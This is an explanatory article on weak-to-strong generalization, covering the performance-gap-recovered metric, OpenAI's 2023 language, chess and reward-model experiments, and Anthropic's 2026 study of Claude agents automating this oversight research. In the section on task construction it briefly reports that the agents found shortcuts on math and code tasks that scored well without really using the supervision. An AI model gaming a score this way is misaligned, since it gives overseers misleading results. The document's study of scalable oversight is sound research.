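# Weak-to-strong generalization in reward modeling, reasoning and agentic tasks

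## What weak-to-strong generalization is and how it is measured

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns a task from a less capable model's answers and ends up better at the task than the model that supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the name and made the first broad measurements in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to study a problem of human oversight before it fully arrives.

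The problem arises from how developers train chat assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's responses, and further training makes the model produce more of the kinds they rated highly. The method depends on raters being able to tell good responses from bad ones. Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code. No human could reliably check whether the code is safe to run or does what the user asked. People would then be supervising a system more capable than themselves, and in 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to test this on.

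OpenAI's researchers put a small model in the place of the human overseer and a large model in the place of the future system. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's plain-language summary of the work, calls this a simple analogy. The setup is convenient because both models already exist, the experiments need no human raters, and the experimenters have the correct answers, which a real overseer would lack.

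A student trained to reproduce its supervisor's answers might also reproduce the mistakes and end up only as accurate as the supervisor. But a large model may have already learned the ability from its pretraining text, in which case the supervisor's answers only have to show it which task to do. Researchers call it elicitation when training gets a model to use an ability it already has instead of teaching it a new one.

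### The three steps

The procedure is easiest to follow on the language tasks, where the team split each dataset in half and kept a separate test set.

The weak supervisor was a small pretrained model, fine-tuned (trained a little further) on the first half with correct labels. Its answers on the second half, errors included, were the weak labels.

To create the strong student, they fine-tuned a larger model on the second half, using the weak labels as targets instead of ground-truth labels. This method is called naive fine-tuning when the experimenters do nothing to correct for the supervisor's errors.

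For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels. The resulting score, called the strong ceiling, is used as an estimate of the large model's full ability on the task.

All the language models were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that had not yet been trained as assistants. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues use "GPT-2-level" to describe a supervisor from this family with roughly the ability of GPT-2, which was not itself in the series.

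This design relies on correct labels, which are unavailable for a task that nobody can grade. It uses them to train the supervisor and the ceiling model, and to score every model at the end. The team also checked results against them many times while developing its methods, and held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks to guard against tuning to the test.

### Performance gap recovered

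The three scores combine into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 65% on the test set, the student scores 66%, and the ceiling, the same model as the student but trained on correct labels, scores 75%. The student gained one point out of a possible ten, so PGR is 0.10. A student that matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that matched the ceiling would have a PGR of 1.

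PGR is unstable when the supervisor and the ceiling score nearly the same, because it divides the student's gain over the supervisor by the ceiling's gain. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 60.5% and the student 61.5%, the student gains 1.5 points and the ceiling gains 0.5, so PGR is 300%. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone could explain this result. If the ceiling had scored 59.5%, the same student would have a PGR of −300% despite beating both the supervisor and the ceiling.

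Researchers at EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor (Qwen1.5) and an 8-billion-parameter student (Llama 3). They dropped four of their 25 datasets because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored almost perfectly, leaving no gap to recover. Burns and colleagues reported the median performance gap recovered (PGR) across their language tasks, which keeps one extreme ratio from dominating the result.

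Students can also occasionally exceed the "ceiling", because another training method can work better than training on correct labels. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), the students from one method beat their ceiling by an average of 0.11 points on test data like their training data.

PGR can mislead even when its denominator is not close to zero, because the ceiling depends on the student. Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were simple classifiers built on two stronger vision models trained on unlabelled images. The table compares the results with the two invented cases above.

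| Case | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling | Student's gain (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, ordinary gap | 65% | 66% | 75% | 1.0 | 10% |
| Invented, tiny gap | 60% | 61.5% | 60.5% | 1.5 | 300% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 student | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | about 58% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/8 student | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | about 42% |

The ViT-B/8 student is more accurate and gained nearly twice as many points over AlexNet, but its PGR is lower because its higher ceiling makes the gap to recover larger. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), a study of mathematical problem solving, found no meaningful pattern in how PGR varied across supervisors and reported test accuracy in its main results instead. It is safest to read PGR alongside the three scores used to calculate it.

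### Soft labels, preferences and reward models

A weak label can be a bare answer or a probability. On the language tasks, which the team had converted to yes-or-no questions, the supervisor supplied probabilities, known as soft labels. A label of 0.95 and a label of 0.55 both mean yes, but the second is close to a coin toss, and a student that trains on it gets only a slight push. The training objective is the cross-entropy loss, the usual one for such tasks. With $p$ for the student's probability of yes and $q$ for the target, it is

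$$\text{CE}(p, q) = -\left[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

On any single example, this loss is smallest when $p = q$. A student that fitted every weak label perfectly would therefore copy the supervisor, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited training data, naive fine-tuning should give a PGR of zero. The student's advantage over the supervisor depends on it not fitting the labels completely.

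The data behind chat assistants has a different shape. A person reads a conversation $d$ and two candidate responses, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and marks which one is better. Developers use many such pairwise preferences to train a reward model, a model that reads one response at a time and outputs a score, so that responses people prefer get higher scores. Two scores turn into a probability through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

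$$P(c_2 \text{ preferred to } c_1) = \sigma\big(M(d, c_2) - M(d, c_1)\big)$$

Here $M(d,c)$ is the reward model's score for response $c$ in conversation $d$. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 0.5, and a one-point lead gives about 0.73. In the weak-to-strong version, a small reward model computes this probability for each pair, and the large reward model trains on it instead of the human's choice. Developers normally then train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses. Burns and colleagues skipped that step and measured only how often the reward model picked the response that people had preferred. On this data, naive fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

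### The 2023 results on language and chess

The language tasks were 22 public datasets covering topics including ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. The team balanced the classes so that guessing scores 50%. Naive fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had been trained with many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The rise with student size is encouraging because, in the real problem, students keep growing while their human supervisors stay as they are.

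Chess puzzles showed the opposite pattern. Each puzzle, from the website lichess.org, gives the moves that led to a position, and the model has to write the best next move. The supervisors trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions and labelled another 50,000 for the students, and the team tested all the models on 5,000 more. Each weak label was the supervisor's most likely move, without a probability. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, it fell as the student grew.

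PGR also doesn't show whether weak supervision made the student worse. This matters for the chess data because the GPT-4 family had seen chess games in pretraining, and the larger models could already solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. In some cases, a large model trained on a much weaker supervisor's moves did worse than the same model without that training. Its PGR could still be positive because the formula compares the student with its supervisor, not with the student's own performance before fine-tuning. Claiming that weak supervision helped requires that comparison as well.

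Recovery on chess fell as the gap between the models widened, which suggested that several small steps up in size might work better than one large one. This idea, called bootstrapping, is an old one in alignment research. People would align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align the next, and so on. On chess, the smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled fresh puzzles for a larger one still, with two intermediate sizes before the final student. Accuracy had flattened under the naive method, but with bootstrapping it kept rising with student size, and the largest students improved most. Bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks in preliminary trials and none on the chat preference data. Burns and colleagues thought this made sense, because a wider gap had reduced recovery only on chess.

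### Why a student can beat its supervisor

Suppose a supervisor answers no on 30 of 100 similar questions whose correct answer is yes. If the student can find no pattern in the 30, the best it can do is predict a 0.7 probability of yes for every question. That rounds to yes each time, so the student is right on all 100 while its supervisor is right on 70. But if the 30 are the longest questions, a student that picks up on length can fit the supervisor's errors exactly and will be wrong on the same 30.

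Burns and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on a large model's internal representation of science questions. In one version, the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, which guaranteed that the student could imitate it, and the student hardly improved on it. In another, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as that supervisor, and the student did far better than its labels. They also built several sets of weak labels for their language datasets, all with the same error rate, placing the errors on random examples, on the longest or shortest examples, or on those where the ceiling model was least sure. How much the student recovered varied widely across these sets, so a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to what a student will learn from it.

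With real supervisors, the students fell between these extremes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned some of the mistakes. Larger students learned fewer of them, although they had more capacity to imitate. In *On the Emergence of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical account that fits this pattern. They tie the student's expected advantage to misfit, which is how far its predictions depart from the supervisor's. Greater misfit isn't always better, because a student can also reject a correct label.

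Large students depart from their weak supervisors' labels in the right direction partly because they already have the relevant ability, and training only has to elicit it. On seven of the language tasks, the team put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. For the largest models, this often worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels, so the ability was already easy to elicit. Some of it may come from similar questions in the pretraining text, which would make it easier to elicit than a skill no human has written down. The ImageNet students also showed weak-to-strong generalization, though they had seen no class labels in pretraining, which is some evidence that the effect does not depend entirely on such exposure.

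### The auxiliary confidence loss

If the danger is that the student copies errors, one remedy is to let it hold on to its own answer when it disagrees with the label. The method with which Burns and colleagues had most success on the language tasks does this by adding a second term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha \cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

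For a question $x$, $f(x)$ is the student's probability of yes and $f_w(x)$ is the weak label. The term $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's current answer, rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's answer counts relative to the supervisor's. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two cross-entropy terms combine into one with the target $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$.

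For example, suppose the weak label is 0.7, the student's probability is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5. Naive fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.7, which flips its answer to yes. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the student's rounded answer is 0 and the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.7 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.175$, so training makes the student more confident in its no. If no is correct, the student avoids copying its supervisor's error, but if yes is correct, the loss reinforces the student's own mistake. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised it gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, which gives the student some time to learn the task from the weak labels before its own answers count for much.

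With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR across the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI estimated that the resulting performance of GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor was between that of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The students also imitated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, as intended. In a few settings, a student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched its training labels.

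The confidence loss helps only when the gap between the weak and strong models is large. With smaller students it did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning, and EleutherAI's replication, which used an 8-billion-parameter student, found little gain. The loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 usable datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant ($p = 0.135$). The replication did confirm the basic effect outside OpenAI, with a positive PGR on all 21 datasets.

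### Why a binary label is a narrow test

These language results are the strongest in the 2023 work, and all of them come from questions with two possible answers. Each multiple-choice question became several items, one per candidate answer, and the student judged whether the answer in each item was correct. This conversion matters because the student never had to produce an answer itself.

When a question has only two possible answers, a student that rejects its supervisor's wrong answer has also found the right one. This is not true of proofs, programs or research plans. A student might detect that its supervisor's proof fails and still be far from a proof that works. Random errors in two-answer labels also cancel out, as long as the supervisor is right more often than wrong on each kind of question. This may not carry over to open-ended work, because two flawed essays, for example, do not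 average into a good one.

The confidence loss also depends on the yes/no format. Burns and colleagues set the threshold $t$ for each batch so that exactly half of the student's answers rounded to yes, which uses the fact that half the correct answers are yes. They say this balancing is practical only when there are few classes. In early trials on two language tasks, a variant without balancing, which might suit text generation, beat naive fine-tuning but did much worse than the main loss.

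Chess was the only task that required the models to generate an answer, and that answer was a single move with a known solution. Results were weaker on chess, but chess differs from the language tasks in many other ways, so generation may not be the reason. Burns and colleagues listed complicated generative tasks among the extensions still to be tried.

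## The 2023 result on chat reward models

Reward modeling went worst of the three tasks, although it is the closest to how developers train real assistants. Choosing the better of two chat responses has two possible answers, as the language tasks do, so on that count reward modeling should have gone about as well as they did.

### The experiment

Burns and colleagues used a mixture of datasets that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each conversation ends with a user's message and comes with several candidate replies, which human labellers compared in pairs. The replies could come from people or from models stronger than those in the experiment.

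The weak supervisors trained on half of the comparisons and labelled the other half for the students. A language model normally ends in a layer that scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a reward model, the team replaced this layer with one that outputs a single number, so judging a comparison takes two runs of the model, one per reply. Each model trained for one pass through its data.

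The supervisors' pretraining compute ranged from about a ten-millionth to a tenth of GPT-4's. In the paper's summary comparison, a GPT-2-level model supervised a student at about the level of GPT-3.5 on reward modeling, and GPT-4 itself on the language tasks and chess.

The team counted a reward model's prediction as correct when it matched the labeller's choice, so the strong ceiling is a model that predicts people's choices well. In the problem that motivates this work, humans would provide the weak labels. The experiment can show whether a student gets closer to human judgement than its supervisor did, but not whether it surpasses human judgement.

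Accuracy is also only a proxy for what developers want from a reward model. Reinforcement learning on the model's scores pushes an assistant towards whatever scores highest, including replies unlike any in the comparisons. A reward model might agree with people on existing pairs and still give high scores to bad replies that appear during this training, so two reward models with the same accuracy could produce quite different assistants. Burns and colleagues left this training for future work. Their longer-term plan assumes either that a small amount of optimization against such a model will be enough, or that someone can make the model robust to more.

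### How little the students recovered

With naive fine-tuning, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size. PGR rose with student size on the language tasks but stayed roughly flat on reward modeling.

The gains are tiny in percentage points because all the reward models had similar accuracies, between roughly 60% and 72% in the published plots. For example, if the supervisor is right on 62% of comparisons and the ceiling on 70%, a student that is right on 63% has a PGR of 12.5%. That is a little better than usual for this task, but the student's accuracy is only one percentage point higher than the supervisor's.

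In their 2023 preprint, Burns and colleagues concluded from these results that naive RLHF "will likely" scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work. They changed this to "may" in the peer-reviewed 2024 version. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since the experiment used one company's data and left out the reinforcement learning.

### Copying the supervisor within one pass

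The students overfitted even though they saw each comparison only once. Models normally overfit by memorising their training examples, which tends to take several passes through the data. These students instead overfitted to their supervisor's patterns of error, which they repeated on comparisons they had never seen.

Burns and colleagues tracked each student's accuracy against the human verdicts during training. When the supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy typically rose until the end. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before training ended. They had seen similar curves on the language tasks, where they could also replace the supervisor's errors with artificial ones. Students often kept improving throughout training when these errors were random, but when the errors were on the longest examples, an easy pattern to learn,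 students overfitted much faster than they did to a real supervisor. The rise and fall on the preference data suggests that the supervisors' errors there also had a pattern that students could learn.

Student-supervisor agreement, the share of test comparisons on which the two models pick the same reply, is a more direct sign of copying. A student that made no mistakes would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. On this data, as on the language tasks, agreement was often noticeably higher than that, which can only happen if the two models share errors.

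The invented example shows that a student can improve slightly on its supervisor while still making most of the same choices. The student might have got from 62 to 63 by reversing 13 of the supervisor's choices, 7 of them wrong and 6 of them right. The two models then agree on 87 comparisons out of 100. If their errors were independent, models with these accuracies would agree on only about 53. Some overlap would occur without any copying, because both models will tend to fail on the hard pairs, but 87 is far above 53. The published plots for the preference data show similar levels of agreement, between 70% and 100%, even on the comparisons that the supervisor got wrong.

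On the preference data, as on the other tasks, larger students agreed with their supervisors less. But they did not recover a larger share of the performance gap, and their disagreements were not much more likely to be correct.

### The remedies

The team tried four remedies on this data. The table gives their effect on PGR and whether each one needs correct labels.

| Method | Effect on PGR | Needs correct labels to train? |
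|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | about 10%, almost never above 20% | No |
| Bootstrapping through intermediate models | no improvement | No |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | did not work | No |
| Stopping at the best moment | about 5 points higher | Yes |
| Generative fine-tuning first | about 10–20 points higher | No |
| Generative fine-tuning and best-moment stopping | about 30–40% in total | Yes |

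The failure of the confidence loss is the most surprising entry, given how much it had helped on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues acknowledged in OpenAI's announcement that it still didn't work on ChatGPT preference data. They did not explain why, but the arithmetic of agreement suggests a reason. The loss strengthens the student's own answer where it conflicts with the weak label, so it pays off only if the student is usually right in those conflicts. In a two-answer task, the student's gain over the supervisor is

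$$\text{gain} = D\,(2r-1)$$

where $D$ is the share of comparisons on which they disagree and $r$ is how often the student is right when they do. In the invented example, $D$ is 0.13 and the gain is 0.01, so $r$ is about 0.54. A student whose objections are right 54% of the time has little to be confident about.

Because overfitting makes accuracy peak partway through training, one can stop training at the peak. The team found the peak by checking the students against the human verdicts, which they called cheating. The 5-point gain therefore estimates what a perfect stopping rule could add. The estimate is probably slightly high, because picking the best of several noisy readings favours lucky ones. On the language tasks, the same method added 15 points compared with training to the end. So late overfitting reduced the students' accuracy less on the preference data than on the language tasks,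 even though their overall recovery was much worse on the preference data.

### Generative fine-tuning and salience

The remedy that helped most came from the idea of salience. Burns and colleagues call a concept salient when a model already represents it in a form that is easy to elicit. Weak labels might be enough to direct a student model to a salient concept, but a concept it represents only faintly may need better labels. One known way to make a concept more salient without labels is to train the model on a lot of relevant text. For example, after earlier researchers trained a model on online reviews without ratings, sentiment became a prominent feature of its internal representation.

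For reward models, the relevant text was the comparison data. The team took every conversation with each of its candidate replies, including those that labellers had ranked worst, and discarded the rankings. They fine-tuned the base model to predict this text, using the same objective as in pretraining, and then trained it as a reward model on the weak labels, as before. Developers already do something similar, since they usually build a reward model from a model already fine-tuned on examples of good behaviour.

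The extra step improved both the students and the ceiling models trained on the human verdicts, so the team applied it to both before calculating PGR. PGR still rose by about 10–20% against this higher ceiling. These must be percentage points, because a relative rise of 10–20% from a base of 10% would be far too small to give the combined results in the table.

Raising the ceiling makes the comparison fairer but doesn't fully settle it, because the weak supervisors did not take the extra step in the main version of the experiment. If the step adds one point to any model that takes it, the student in the invented example goes from 63 to 64 and the ceiling from 70 to 71, while the supervisor stays at 62. PGR rises from 12.5% to 22%, although the student is still seven points below its ceiling and has learned nothing more from the weak labels. The team also ran a version in which the supervisors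 took the step too, so a uniform one-point gain would have left PGR unchanged. Recovery still improved, which is better evidence that the students were getting more out of the same kind of supervision.

The replies themselves are another possible leak. The verdicts had been removed, but some replies came from people or stronger models, so the students were reading text that may have been better than they could write. The team acknowledged this and suggested repeating the test with replies from weaker models only, but left that for later work.

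Generative fine-tuning, combined with stopping training at the best point, raised recovery to about 30–40% of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues describe this as competitive with the results on language and chess. That is true of the naive results in those settings, but the stopping point was chosen using the true labels.

### Why preferences were harder

Burns and colleagues listed the difference between the language tasks and the reward models as an open question, though their experiments narrow down the possible explanations somewhat.

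A low ceiling is the easiest explanation to set aside. Accuracies in the 60s and low 70s leave a small gap to recover, but a small gap makes PGR erratic rather than low, and PGR stayed near 10% across many pairs of models. Generative fine-tuning also raised the ceiling, so the original ceiling models were below what a model of that size could achieve. The same naive students would have had a lower PGR against the higher ceiling, so 10% is, if anything, an overestimate.

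The labels may also be noisy or the differences too fine. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the researchers, offered this explanation to IEEE Spectrum when the results came out. The answers were less clear cut than on the language tasks, and he said of the replies that "some were subtly better, some were subtly worse." This runs together two things with different effects. Suppose labellers simply pick the wrong reply at random a fraction $n$ of the time. A model whose true accuracy is $a$ then scores

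$$a' = n + (1-2n)\,a$$

on the test. The $n$ drops out when one score is subtracted from another, and the factor $(1-2n)$ appears on both the top and the bottom of PGR, so it cancels too. With 20% noise, true accuracies of 70% for the supervisor, 71% for the student and 80% for the ceiling would show up as 62%, 62.6% and 68%. That looks a lot like the published range, and PGR is 10% either way. Random mistakes in the test labels can therefore explain why all the scores are low, but they cannot explain why recovery is.

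Subtle differences between replies could still hurt the student through the weak labels, because a small supervisor that can barely tell two replies apart will give a label close to 0.5. One way to check would be to train only on the comparisons where the supervisor is most confident. Burns and colleagues tried this on the language tasks and chess, keeping the most confident 5–20% of examples. It helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but not when they were 70–80% accurate. The weaker reward-model supervisors were close to 60% accurate, so it might well have helped there, but the team reported the test only for the other two tasks.

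Because the preferences are subtle, the ceiling models may also have learned something from the human verdicts that they did not know before. Labellers follow instructions and have habits, and a large model can learn these from many thousands of verdicts. A small supervisor may learn them poorly and pass on even less. In that case, part of the gap would come from what the human verdicts taught the ceiling models, which weak labels could not elicit from the student because it never knew it. Whether this happened depends on what the labellers were told and how often they agreed with each other.

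The overfitting and the high agreement are more direct evidence of copied errors, but it is unclear how much of the missing 90% those errors explain. Stopping training at the perfect time recovered only 5 points, so errors that students learn late in training explain little of the gap. But early stopping does not prevent errors that a student learns at the same time as the task. To see how bad copying could get, the team added a sentence to each language-task prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict on the answer, which made imitation trivial. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with naive fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The preference data shows a milder version of this pattern, with poor naive recovery and an ineffective confidence loss. That may point to copying, but the pattern would probably look the same if the student barely represented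 the concept.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a theoretical paper on choosing among several weak supervisors, suggests why some supervisors' errors do more harm than others'. It analyses a simplified student that reproduces only some of its supervisors' errors. Only those errors affect the student's accuracy, so the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another. If this holds for language models, the chat supervisors may have made the kind of errors that large language models learn easily.

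Burns and colleagues proposed salience as the explanation, suggesting in the peer-reviewed version that pretrained models may not naturally represent the comparison of two chat replies. This is plausible, because pretraining text contains plenty of science questions and reviews but few cases of someone ranking two answers from an assistant. The main evidence is the gain from generative fine-tuning, but it is indirect, because reading the replies may have helped students in other ways.

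The team measured salience more directly on language tasks, using prompting and linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's internal activations. If it does well, the model already represents the answer in an accessible form. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels scored 72% on average, against 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. When the team first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe scored 78%, which also beat the students trained only on weak labels. Weak supervision had made the right answer easier to find in the model's activations, even when its outputs didn't show it. The same test on reward models would show whether those students had also learned to represent human preferences that their outputs don't reflect.

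Repeating the team's random-flip test on the human verdicts would distinguish copied errors from the other two explanations. If a student trained on the flipped verdicts did well, the problem would be the pattern of the supervisor's errors. If it did badly, the problem would be the preferences themselves or how the student represents them. Only OpenAI can run this test on the original chat data, because the comparisons are private. Outsiders also cannot check how often its labellers agreed or how close the replies were, so subtle labels, copied errors and low salience all remain possible.

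Public preference data is open to study, unlike ChatGPT's, but it may not have the same problem. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* applies the same supervisor, student and ceiling design to preference data from several sources, and in 2026 automated researchers reached a PGR of 0.97 on public preference data. That result shows that weak supervision can work on preference data, but it doesn't explain why weak supervision failed on ChatGPT's.

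## Automated researchers working on weak-to-strong supervision

The PGR of 0.97 on public preference data came from an experiment on automated research as well as weak-to-strong supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents the problem that Burns and colleagues had posed. The agents proposed ways to raise PGR, wrote the code, trained the models and decided what to try next.

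Wen and colleagues argue that alignment research has more promising ideas than people to pursue them, so handing the well-specified problems to agents would free people for the vaguer ones. They chose weak-to-strong supervision because it is outcome-gradable, meaning that software can score the result against a known standard. The score is a single number, PGR on a test set, which an agent can check after every attempt. Wen and colleagues also hoped that a general solution would later help with problems that have no such score.

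### Models and data

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a chat model with half a billion parameters. The strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model with four billion parameters and no chat training. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because it left a substantial performance gap to recover, while the supervisor still did better than guessing. Each fine-tuning run also took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

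They built three tasks and turned each one into a choice between two answers. Every task had two test sets, one like the training data (in-distribution) and one that differed from it (out-of-distribution).

| Task | What the model decides | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
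| Math verification | Whether a solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Code verification | Whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The HelpSteer sets are public collections of rated chat replies, and RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are public tests for reward models. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and TACO is a collection of programming problems sorted by difficulty. On the math and code tasks, the student only judges work that another model wrote, so they do not test whether the student can write a proof or program itself.

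Wen and colleagues tried to remove patterns that would let a model guess the answer without understanding the question. In the code data, for example, half of the programs at each difficulty level are correct, so a model cannot guess correctness from difficulty alone. These precautions worked better on chat than on math and code, where the agents found ways to score well without using the weak labels or the strong model's own knowledge. The team therefore had the agents search for methods only on the chat data, and used math and code to test whether finished methods worked on other tasks.

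### The human baseline

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The first was naive fine-tuning. The second trained the strong model only on the labels the weak supervisor was most confident about. The third, unsupervised elicitation, built on the answers the strong model gave before fine-tuning. The fourth, critic training, used reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge. They also tried asking the strong model directly, with an optimized prompt that Anthropic had used on its own pretrained models.

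The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preference, using combined in-distribution and out-of-distribution test data. Most of the baselines scored around 0.2. That is about twice the 10% that Burns and colleagues usually recovered on ChatGPT's preference data, but the models and data differ, and 0.23 is the best score among several tuned methods.

The list of baselines also shows that Wen and colleagues had widened the problem. Burns and colleagues asked how far a student generalizes beyond its supervisor's labels. Wen and colleagues accepted any method that brought the strong model closer to its ceiling, whether or not it relied on that kind of generalization, so a method could do well while making little use of the supervisor.

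### Nine agents and a scoring server

The research team consisted of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Each copy had its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with the humans' baseline implementations and helper code for training models. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to shared storage. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from every sandbox and kept them behind a remote server. An agent sent its student's predictions to the server, which returned a PGR.

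After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent began with a different research direction, which the researchers deliberately kept short and vague. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes one, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary for a general audience, mentions two more, which pointed one agent to tools for inspecting a model's internals and another to reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents worked without assigned directions, progressed more slowly, and ended at almost three times the human baseline, or a little below 0.69.

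The researchers traced this difference to how quickly the undirected agents converged on the same few ideas. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (the student learns from its own predictions) or data filtering. Then they tracked how evenly the agents were spread across the families, using Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. The entropy is 3.17 bits when nine agents work on nine different families and zero when they all work on the same one. Without assigned directions, the entropy fell quickly as the agents converged on families like self-training, but assigning directions prevented this.

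In early trials, agents did worse when given more detailed guidance. The researchers prescribed a workflow of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, running a small test, training in full and analysing the results. Agents without this workflow did better because they ran experiments that used little compute to check an assumption before starting a full training run. Agents given a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also did much worse than agents given vague directions. Many of the listed ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and the list leaned heavily towards a few families. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons at full scale.

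They also worried that the agents would raise PGR by piling up tricks, which would make a method hard to reuse. Complexity, measured by either lines of code or Claude's own rating, did rise with PGR early in the search, but it later levelled off while PGR kept rising.

The comparison favored the agents. The two researchers tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the humans' code. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours in total, against the agents' 800. The study shows that $18,000 of agent work produced much better results than a week of careful human tuning, but not what the same two people would have found with 800 hours and the freedom to invent methods.

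### The posterior-label method

One of the agents' methods replaces each weak label with a better estimate of the right answer before the student trains on it. The method scored 0.78 on chat preference, and Wen and colleagues later tried it on one of Anthropic's models.

The method starts by asking the strong model, before any training, which of two replies is better, A or B. It records how much more probable the model makes one letter than the other. The answer can depend on the wording of the question and the order of the replies, so the method asks several times. For example, three wordings in both orders give six readings of the same pair. The method combines these readings into a prior, the probability that A is better, estimated without the weak label.

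Next, the method estimates how far to trust the weak supervisor on that pair. This takes two rates: how often the supervisor says B when A is right, and how often it says B when B is right. The rates vary from pair to pair, depending on

- how confident the supervisor was,
- the strong model's average reading,
- how stable that reading was across wordings and orders,
- and whether the two models agreed.

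Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the weak label. Suppose the strong model gives response A a 70% chance of being better, and the weak label says B. On pairs like this one, the supervisor says B 20% of the time when A is right and 70% of the time when B is right. The posterior probability of A is

$$P(A \mid \text{label B}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.14}{0.35} = 0.40$$

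So the student trains on a target of 40% for A and 60% for B, with the weak label narrowly reversing the strong model's preference for A. If the strong model had given A more than about 78%, the posterior would still have favoured A. If the supervisor were equally likely to choose B whichever reply was right, its label would carry no information and the posterior for A would remain at 70%.

The less obvious step is estimating the supervisor's error rates without any correct answers. The method treats the right answer as unknown and looks for the rates that make the observed weak labels most likely, given the strong model's prior. A simplified case with two groups of pairs shows how this can work. In one group, the strong model gives A a 90% chance and the supervisor picks A 75% of the time. In the other, the strong model gives A 10% and the supervisor picks A 35% of the time. Write $a$ for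 how often the supervisor picks A when A is right, and $b$ for how often it picks A when B is right. If the strong model's percentages are accurate, then

$$0.9a + 0.1b = 0.75, \qquad 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.35$$

which gives $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$. The supervisor therefore says B 20% of the time when A is right and 70% of the time when B is right, as in the example above.

The student trains on the posterior labels. Once trained, it is a better judge than the original strong model, so the method re-estimates the supervisor's reliability with the help of the student's predictions, computes new posteriors and trains again. It runs this loop twice. Alternating between guessing the hidden answers and re-estimating the error rates is called expectation–maximization (EM). The correction happens only in training, and the finished student judges new pairs on its own.

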